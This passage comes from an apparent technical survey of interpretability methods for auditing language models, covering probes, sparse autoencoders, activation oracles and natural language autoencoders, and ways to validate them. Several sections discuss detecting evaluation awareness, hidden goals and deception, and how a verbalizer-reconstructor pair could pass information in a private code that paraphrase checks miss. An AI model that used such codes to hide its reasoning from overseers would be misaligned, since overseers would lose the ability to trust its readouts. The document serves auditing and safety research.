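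Labelling the training data is the main difficulty. People can label refund requests by reading them, but an auditor who wants to detect evaluation awareness can usually label only whether a prompt is a test, not whether the model recognised it as one. A probe trained on those labels may learn the formatting of test prompts and still score well. Varying everything except the property of interest helps prevent this. When Gurnee and colleagues needed directions for unspoken intermediates such as "China", they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all intermediates, which gave a usable direction without further training.

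In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking a probe by training another of the same kind on arbitrary labels. If the second probe is almost as accurate, the first probe's accuracy comes largely from its own capacity to learn. A probe that has learned the wrong property usually becomes less accurate on new kinds of input. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, for instance, did far worse on kinds of lie missing from their training data. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the activations.

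### Probes that learn without labels

Labels run out where auditors most need them, on questions that people can't answer reliably. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a model's representation of truth without labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes (x⁺) and one answering no (x⁻). Exactly one of the two should be true, so they trained a probe p to minimise

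[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for giving both statements a probability of 0.5. The terms add up to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.25 when both are 0.5. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average activation for "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activation, and did the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe couldn't just detect the word "yes". Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

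The formula's weakness is that properties other than truth also satisfy it. A probe that gives (1, 0) to every pair whose question mentions a banana and (0, 1) to every other pair would get a perfect score of zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They also added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to text that the models had to classify, and the unsupervised methods often separated the examples by the added word instead of the correct answer. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes, including ones trained with labels, could fail when statements were simply negated.

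A probe that tracks what a human evaluator would believe satisfies the formula just as well as one that tracks the truth, because a person who believes a statement normally rejects its opposite. The formula therefore can't distinguish Christiano and colleagues' direct translator from their human simulator. Auditors can still use unsupervised probes to find directions worth testing, but they shouldn't assume that a probe's output shows what the model represents as true.

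### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor may have neither a question nor a word for what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations. It first calculates how strongly each feature is present and then tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_e · h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d · f + b_d

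ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f lists the strengths of the features, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. A larger λ gives shorter and more readable descriptions but loses more of the activation. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few recurring directions, and it leaves part of each activation unexplained.

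Training a sparse autoencoder needs no labeled data, but it produces only numbered features. To find out what feature 4,217 represents, a person or another language model looks at the passages where it is strongest and writes a label. The label can be wrong even when the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well. If the strongest passages all describe accounting fraud, someone may label the feature "fraud" when it responds to any discussion of company accounts. A good check is whether the label predicts the feature's strength on new passages, including some where the feature is weak. Labels that fail this check suggest a problem, as do features that are active on almost every passage.

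Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones. Sparse autoencoders also cost more. *J-Space* notes that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, said training costs were a barrier outside large laboratories.

Sparse autoencoders also give some evidence about the large part of an activation that lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of features pointed close to the J-space, and that the rest mostly represented low-level syntax and bookkeeping. This makes it less likely that most of the variance outside the J-space consists of hidden judgements, although it could still include a few important ones.

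### Choosing a reader

| What the auditor already suspects | Reader to try first | What it needs | How failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing specific | J-lens, or the logit lens in later layers if nobody has fitted a J-lens | One fitted matrix per layer; nothing for the logit lens | Noise, word fragments, or only the next word |
| A concept with a one-word name | J-lens, with the words and layers fixed in advance | A list of relevant words | The word appears because the topic is related |
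| A concept whose name takes several tokens | Template lens | Passages leading up to each word | The final answer appears too early, or the same few words appear everywhere |
| That the model settled on its answer early | Tuned lens | A trained correction for each layer | The words stay the same when the prompt changes |
| A definite property, with known examples | Linear probe | Labelled examples with and without the property | Accuracy drops on new kinds of input |
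| A property that people can't label reliably | Unsupervised probe, only as a source of leads | Pairs of opposite statements | It separates the statements by some unrelated feature |
| Something with no obvious name | Sparse autoencoder | A trained dictionary, and labels for its features | Poor reconstruction, or labels that don't predict when a feature is active |

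## Reading activations as sentences

A lens produces single words and a probe produces a number, so neither can directly express a result such as "the user is probably writing in a second language". Two kinds of tool use a language model to turn activations into sentences. An activation oracle answers an auditor's questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes one without a question.

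### Putting an activation where a word would go

A language model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, before its first layer runs. The layers will process any vector they receive, so researchers can replace an embedding with an activation saved from another run. Early methods, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, put an activation into a copy of the same model, with no extra training, and had the copy describe it. The descriptions were often unreliable because activations from the middle of a network are quite different from the embeddings the first layer normally receives.

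In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026; preprint 2024) trained the copy to cope with this difference. The name refers to the task of answering questions about a model's latent, or internal, states. The main difficulty was finding training examples, since nobody can look up what an activation means. They therefore gave the model instructions that determine the answer, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", with the reply "It be blue, matey". Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, then wrote questions and answers about these conversations, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".

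The researchers took activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, inserted them at the start of the copy and added the question. They trained the copy, which they call the decoder, to answer correctly, using 16,732 examples covering goals, personas and information in the prompt.

A decoder given the activations at the word "pirate" could simply recover the word from the traces they contain. For some examples, the researchers therefore supplied only the activations from the question about the sky, which can still carry information about the pirate because layers draw on earlier positions.

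In one test, the model posed as one of 25 scientists. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, yet it identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the full conversation. When the model posed as Claude Shannon and hinted at codebreaking, GPT-4 couldn't distinguish him from Alan Turing, but the decoder's answers pointed to Shannon. However, the model's prompt had named the persona, so the test shows that a decoder can recover a hidden instruction, which is easier to verify than a conclusion the model reached by itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalization beyond the training examples as an open problem for LatentQA.

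Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve generalization with more varied training. Their group included several Anthropic researchers. If an auditor has three activations from layer 18, the oracle's prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

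h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a v of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). Karvonen and colleagues add the activation because replacing h, as in LatentQA, made the vectors grow too much during training.

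They trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, from the LatentQA data;
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true;
- passages in which the oracle sees the activations for up to 20 tokens and has to predict the tokens just before or after them.

The passages need no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

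An auditor can ask a trained oracle about the assistant's tone, the user, or a word the model is hiding. The oracle can also read the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. Karvonen and colleagues gave oracles this difference and asked the open question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" On average, an auditing agent could use the answers to identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. Oracles also recovered secret words more often than other interpretability tools did, but only in a minority of trials.

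### Questions that suggest an answer

An oracle usually answers even when the activation doesn't contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses and note that they didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty. An auditor therefore can't tell from a confident tone whether an answer is right.

An oracle can also infer something that the original model never inferred. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to guess nationalities might combine those facts and answer "Irish". Even if the answer were correct, the audited model would not have computed it. A linear probe has less capacity to make this mistake.

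The wording of the question is another source of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, a model deliberately gave a poor answer for safety reasons. The question to the oracle could leave the reason open ("Why did the assistant answer with this?") or suggest a plausible one ("Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"). When the topic was bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. These oracles were trained with a minimal recipe on a single narrow dataset, so the 10% figure may not apply to better ones.

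Researchers can write training answers only for cases where they know what the activation should contain, usually because that information was in the prompt. Rewording the training data won't fix this limitation. An oracle that does well on those cases may have learned only to predict what an informed person would expect, like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator.

It seems best to choose several wordings of each question in advance, including some that suggest a false answer. If an oracle answers yes when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the auditor should also ask whether the model thinks the user is Finnish. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and used a separate set of prompts to choose between them. This is reasonable when the right answer is known for some cases, but an auditor without such cases can't tell which wording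 is better.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that compresses something and then rebuilds the original from the compressed version. In an NLA, the compressed version is English text. The NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer that writes the text and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from it. One round of training goes as follows:

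1. The original model processes some text, and the software saves the activation h at a chosen layer and position.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one special token. It writes four or five short passages describing h.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the description. A learned matrix and offset turn its activation at the last token into a guess, ĥ.
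4. The software compares ĥ with h and adjusts both copies to reduce the error.

The error, or reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the two vectors:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to a length of 1 before comparing them. The original model doesn't change during training, and the verbalizer is given no labels for what the activations mean.

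Unmodified copies don't work well, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. The developers therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. For example, when a passage on Korean history stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to come next. The verbalizer then learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

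The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, but also Claude's assumptions about what happens inside a language model. The developers acknowledge that their instructions to Claude steer it toward certain answers and introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant.

After the warm start, the reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, in which small changes to its weights steadily reduce the error. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because its weights affect the error only through the words it happens to sample. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a higher reward. Apart from some rescaling of the error, the reward is

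reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the verbalizer could gradually adopt any string of symbols that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

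### A reconstruction score worked out by hand

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the test set consists of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). From the verbalizer's descriptions, the reconstructor produces (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.8, 0.6). The squared errors are

(1 − 0.96)² + (0 − 0.28)² = 0.08

(−1 + 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.40

and their average is 0.24. Researchers compare this with the error from always guessing the average activation. Here that average is (0, 0), which is at a squared distance of 1 from both activations. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore

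FVE = 1 − 0.24 / 1 = 0.76

An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can contain false statements without lowering the FVE, so an FVE of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% of the statements in the descriptions are true. Suppose the verbalizer described (1, 0) as "a children's verse about a rabbit, first published in 1923", and the date was made up. If the reconstructor ignored the date, the error would still be 0.08, and training would not penalize the false date.

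FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, yet it did best on four of the five tests that checked whether descriptions contained information the developers expected to find. Scores on all five tests improved during training, but sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model given the full text would probably have done well on all five tests, so they don't show that an auditor needed the activations.

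NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing one layer at every position of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. The developers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. An auditor usually has to choose one layer and a set of positions before reading any descriptions.

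Auditors may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of the model it was trained on. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model tested.

### Checking the text for hidden codes

Since the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that people can't read. The text might look like an ordinary description but carry the real information in its paragraph order or odd word choices. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor should have done much worse on the altered text if the information depended on exact wording, but FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow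 during training. Shortening descriptions to a few sentences or removing contradictory claims caused larger drops, though those changes also removed content.

Outside researchers' tests of released NLAs for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another model reword descriptions without changing their meaning. This damaged reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing them with descriptions from other conversations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also found that reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed without the content words.

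These tests make it unlikely that the published NLAs depend heavily on the order or phrasing of their text. The tests are less able to detect codes in the content words. If a verbalizer used "red" to signal something unrelated to colour, a good paraphrase would keep "red" and so preserve the code.

Dingeto found such codes in miniature NLAs trained on templated stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. A second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output depended much less on the false words but still used the true ones. The first reconstructor had therefore learned a private convention, which a paraphrase might not have exposed. These stories and scenes are much simpler than ordinary text, and nobody has shown the same thing in a large NLA. An auditor who commissions an NLA could still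 ask for an independent reconstructor as an additional check.

### False claims in the descriptions

Confabulation is a much more common problem than hidden codes. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit", and it did use that rhyme. But they also listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text, which it wasn't. An auditor can find this kind of mistake by checking the descriptions against the input.

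Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the input. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved, so more training of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem. The descriptions' writing also got steadily worse.

Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. Most of the false claims were related to the text, which makes them harder to notice than random errors.

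Dingeto's results suggest that the verbalizer may get details wrong partly because they are often missing from the activation at the position being described, so it has to guess. He took 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen NLA's descriptions, changed each to a false alternative, and looked for a drop in the reconstruction score. By his main threshold, the score dropped for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because when he knew an activation contained a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. But probes also had much more trouble recovering specific facts than the general subject.

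Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separately described the activations at each of the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. The ten descriptions are not independent, however, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could make the same wrong inference each time.

The reconstructor provides weaker evidence of whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

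All of these measurements concern claims about the input. A claim that the model is "trying to appear helpful" can't be checked against a transcript. Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors report the error rate for checkable claims and treat it as the lowest plausible error rate for claims about what the model is doing. That is a sensible precaution, but the error rate for those claims could be lower. An activation might contain a clear signal about the model's next step and only a faint trace of a name from three paragraphs earlier, in which case claims about the next step could be more reliable.

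### A reading that led to faulty training data

The developers advise auditors to read descriptions for recurring themes, treat those themes as hypotheses, and confirm them with another method. Their most convincing example concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language.

In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. "Russian" already appeared in the descriptions of positions before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

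The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. They counted how often the descriptions named each language. Well before the reply, the descriptions named the language the model would eventually use, and they almost never named other foreign languages. The NLA was therefore not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

This led them to suspect that some training examples contained a Russian user's message translated into English but a reply left in Russian. Such examples would have taught the model to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They later found such examples in the training data.

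Reading descriptions had an advantage over asking an oracle here, because nobody would have known to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Asking would also have given the oracle the answer. The confirmation didn't depend on the NLA, since anyone with access to the training data could check that the messages were in English and the replies were not.

The discovery shows that the NLA pointed to a real fault, and the faulty examples offer a good explanation for the behaviour. It doesn't show that the model had anything like a belief about the user's background. The model might have learned to associate certain phrases directly with Russian replies, and the verbalizer, itself a language model, might have added the story about a non-native speaker. Retraining without the faulty examples would be a good test of whether they caused the problem, but it wouldn't show whether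 the model had such a belief or only the direct association.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's October 2026 objection concerns this difference between finding a state and explaining it. A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, as in their example of a state that occurs on words like "sorry".

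They compare reconstruction with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers proposed that the model first identified Texas and then used Texas to find Austin. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have proved their explanation wrong, because the replacement should not have produced that answer if the model had not been using "Texas" in that way.

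Reconstruction includes no such prediction. Šekrst and Geld imagine two descriptions of the Texas activation, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each, both would get the same score. But only the first gives any idea of how the model got from the question to the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the deletion experiment as a sign that true claims matter more to reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld point out that false claims close to the subject also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards any wording, true or not, that brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original. They add that the share of false claims should have fallen if training favoured truth.

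Denamganaï tested a related prediction on one of the Qwen NLAs. He used the reconstructor to turn pairs of descriptions into activations, then checked which was closer to the original activation. The description written for that activation produced the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. He then compared it with a copy in which he had altered one claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The unaltered description produced the closer match only 60.2% of the time in 35 conversations. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the test may have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

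This fits the objection well, but Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and NLAs often get details wrong. If "trademark" was already a mistake, the judge had no reason to prefer it to "copyright". He also tested only claims about the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how well an NLA describes a model's plans or reasons, which is Šekrst and Geld's main concern.

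Their argument shows that a high reconstruction score isn't evidence for a claim about what an activation does, but not that such claims are usually false. Labels for sparse autoencoder features have a similar weakness. The danger is greater with NLAs because an unsupported claim can appear in a fluent sentence next to claims that may be well supported. Anthropic made this worse by announcing the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", although it also warned that descriptions can be wrong.

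### When there is nothing to check against

The developers agree that reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't prove the description is correct, so they recommend confirming it by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for ordinary behaviour but fails in the cases that matter most. Researchers could search the training data for faulty translations, for example, but there is no independent record of whether a model suspects a test, is pursuing a hidden goal or is planning to deceive someone. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model organism, a model trained to have a known property, and check descriptions against it, but they have no known goal to check against in a commercial model.

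They are right that auditors can't check these descriptions against a known answer, but auditors may still be able to confirm them by predicting what will happen if someone changes the activation. The Dallas experiment tested such a prediction and didn't need a record of what the model was thinking. Auditors can make similar predictions about suspicion or deception. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing the doubtful part of a description and using the resulting change in the activation to test the model's behaviour, a method the developers have already used.

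Even when a test of this kind succeeds, the result may fit more than one description of the activation. Suppose an NLA indicates that a model suspects it is being evaluated, and weakening the relevant activation makes the model behave badly. The activation might still only track artificial-sounding text, so Šekrst and Geld's doubt about evaluation awareness would remain.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. From either description, the auditor can conclude that the model's good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Concluding that the model recognised the test and deliberately hid its intentions would require much more evidence, because the experiment did not settle that part of the description.

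The same applies to the Russian replies. An auditor could record that references to Russian appeared in the readings before the reply and that the training data contained mismatched translations. The idea that the model believed the user was Russian should remain a hypothesis.

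## Testing that a result is the network's own and that it was used

The NLA's description of a Russian-speaking user could have been a guess. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 did represent the user as Russian, it might not have used that information when it chose a language. An auditor needs to test these two possibilities separately. Comparing the NLA with other readers given less information can show whether the NLA guessed, and changing the activation can show whether the network used the information.

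### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang's check with arbitrary labels, which they call a control task, measures how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own learning. Suppose an auditor trains a probe to decide from a word's activation whether the word is a noun. For the control task, the auditor flips a coin for each word in the vocabulary and gives the word that label wherever it appears. The network can't have computed these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, both measured on new sentences that contain the same words:

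selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose a linear probe scores 94% on the real labels and 66% on the random ones, a selectivity of 28 points, while a probe with an extra layer scores 96% and 91%, a selectivity of only 5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising a list of nouns, so the auditor should trust the linear one more. These numbers are invented, but Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern in real probes for parts of speech. Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did.

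The random labels have to be learnable. If the auditor flips a coin for each customer message and tests on new messages, every probe will score about 50%, so even a powerful one will look selective. The labels need to belong to items that recur, such as words or product names, and the auditor needs enough of these items that a probe can't simply memorise their labels. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations, so it could easily memorise random labels for 200 product names.

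### Networks that can't have computed the result

An auditor can also train the same kind of reader on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still contain information about the input words. If a probe trained on them does almost as well as the original probe, the accuracy comes mainly from the input and the probe. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed this comparison because they fitted random networks perfectly.

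Comparison with a random network is less useful for an activation oracle that has already been trained. The random network's activations are unlike any in the oracle's training data, so the oracle would probably fail on them whether or not it normally reads activations correctly. A closely related model that lacks the property in question is a better comparison.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. A user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the J-lens readout for Sonnet 4.5 included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, it included "safe" and "safely". The base model gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Both models received the same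 message, so the message alone can't explain the warnings.

### When the text alone gives the answer

For tools that read activations and answer questions in sentences, the most important comparison is an input-only baseline. The auditor gives a language model the original text and the same question, but no activations. If this model answers as well as the tool, the tool's success is no evidence that it detected anything beyond the text.

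The baseline has to receive all the input the network received. For example, Pan and colleagues' decoder identified scientists better than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 had not received the prompt that named the scientists.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran input-only baselines on tests that earlier researchers had used to evaluate such readers. They define privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They studied Patchscopes without extra training and the trained decoder from *LatentQA*.

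The tests covered six kinds of simple fact, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company that makes a product. One copy of a model processed text that named the subject. A second copy received the activations and a question, and its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. The baseline was the same model given the text and the question directly. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decoder and the baseline both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the baseline scored 0.68, the decoder 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Llama decoder beat the baseline on both kinds of question about athletes but lost on others.

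Li and colleagues tested whether the decoder could have relied only on the text. They trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, which contained mistakes, and its average score was again 0.64. A decoder could therefore have done equally well by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, though the equal scores don't prove that it did.

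### People who exist in only one model

Both copies of the model had already learned the facts in those tests. Li and colleagues therefore invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target model on made-up biographies and interviews, so that only the target model, not the reader, contained facts about these people.

In the first version of the training data, people's attributes fitted what someone might guess from their names. The decoder gave the right country 72% of the time, although it had never encountered the people. The researchers then trained a target on a version with the attributes shuffled, and the decoder's score for countries fell to 3%. On this target's activations, the decoder's answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing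 from the names.

In a third version, the names and attributes were entirely made up, and both methods scored zero. The researchers then built a larger made-up set and taught it to the reader as well. They also reversed the original arrangement, so only the reader knew the people. The table gives average scores across the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the fantasy facts | Trained decoder | Patchscopes |
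| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A reader that described the target's knowledge should succeed when only the target has learned the facts and fail when only the reader has, but the opposite happened. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the larger set had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing would score around 0.1 or more. Patchscopes also has an advantage because it gets many attempts at each question. But the decoder scored 0.45 on favourite foods when the target had learned nothing about the people, which is hard to explain by guessing.

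The zeros are weaker evidence because the researchers read only the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers, and the target may not have retrieved a person's attributes by then. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25 on the larger set, which isn't strong evidence that the activations contained the attributes. This doesn't affect the result for a target that lacked this information, since an accurate reader would have found nothing there.

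Both methods are fairly old, and the models had only 8 billion parameters. Activation oracles and NLAs have been trained differently, and often much more extensively, so they may do better. Li and colleagues still consider such readers promising, and suggest testing them on inputs where the target and the reader would give different answers. If giving the reader the target's activations changes its answer to the target's, the reader is probably using those activations.

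An auditor can do the same without inventing people. Before trusting an oracle's claim that a customer service model has inferred that a user is a minor, the auditor could give the conversation to the oracle's underlying model and ask how old the user seems. If that model also answers that the user is a minor, the oracle may be right, but the auditor still has no evidence that the customer service model made that inference.

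### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers test whether a network used a result by changing the activation, running the remaining layers and checking whether the output changes as expected from the result's content. For example, in an activation h = (3, 1, 2), the first number could be the strength of "spider", the second the strength of "ant" and the third everything else.

Removal, which researchers also call ablation, subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along a chosen direction v:

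h′ = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] · v

With v = (1, 0, 0), the direction for "spider", this gives (0, 1, 2). If the network was relying on "spider", its answers to questions about the spider should get worse.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + α · v

Adding twice the "ant" direction, (0, 1, 0), gives (3, 3, 2). Steering shows what the network does when a concept is present, but it can't show that the network was already using the concept. It can still show that a direction does more than make the model say a word. When Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" direction in this way, Claude named lightning at the point where it had to report a thought, but not earlier in its reply.

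Swapping exchanges the strengths of two concepts and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the J-lens vectors for the two concepts, and c lists how much of each the activation contains. The function σ exchanges the two entries of c. In the example, the calculation is:

c = (3, 1)

σ(c) = (1, 3)

σ(c) − c = (−2, 2)

V(σ(c) − c) = (−2, 2, 0)

h′ = (3, 1, 2) + (−2, 2, 0) = (1, 3, 2)

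"Ant" is now as strong as "spider" was, and the third number is still 2.

Real J-lens vectors usually overlap, so measuring each one separately would count some of the activation twice. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (1, 0). The dot product of the activation and the "ant" vector is 0.6, as if "ant" were partly present. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by calculating c = V†h, where h is the activation and V† is the pseudoinverse of V, the matrix with the two vectors as its columns. The entries of c are the amounts of the two vectors that together best reproduce the activation. Here they are 1 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", and swapping them turns the activation into (0.6, 0.8), the "ant" vector.

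### From spiders to ants

Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer about the web-spinning animal from "8" to "6". This is a good test of whether Claude used "spider", because "spider" is only a step towards the answer. If it had been present but unused, the swap shouldn't have produced the number of legs on an ant. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

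The swap might instead have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" vector contains a bit of "eight" and the "ant" vector a bit of "six". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the "spider" swap had changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. But swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model probably used "spider" before it had worked out "eight".

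Swaps can also test whether a model plans ahead. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" internally changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, which suggests the model was already choosing words to suit the planned rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues used a different method in their 2025 Dallas experiment. They replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld explain that these features came from a substitute model that researchers had trained to imitate Claude and built to be easier to read. But the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude, and features that misrepresented Claude's computation would tend to predict effects that didn't appear in Claude's answers. This greatly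 weakens the objection that the experiment explains only the substitute, but doesn't eliminate it, because the features still belong to the substitute.

### Editing a description and steering with the difference

An NLA lets researchers describe a change in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, using a description of the activation at the end of its first line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor then turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, ĥ_original and ĥ_edited, and the researchers steered the model with the difference:

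Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's length. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share, so mediocre reconstructions can still yield a useful direction.

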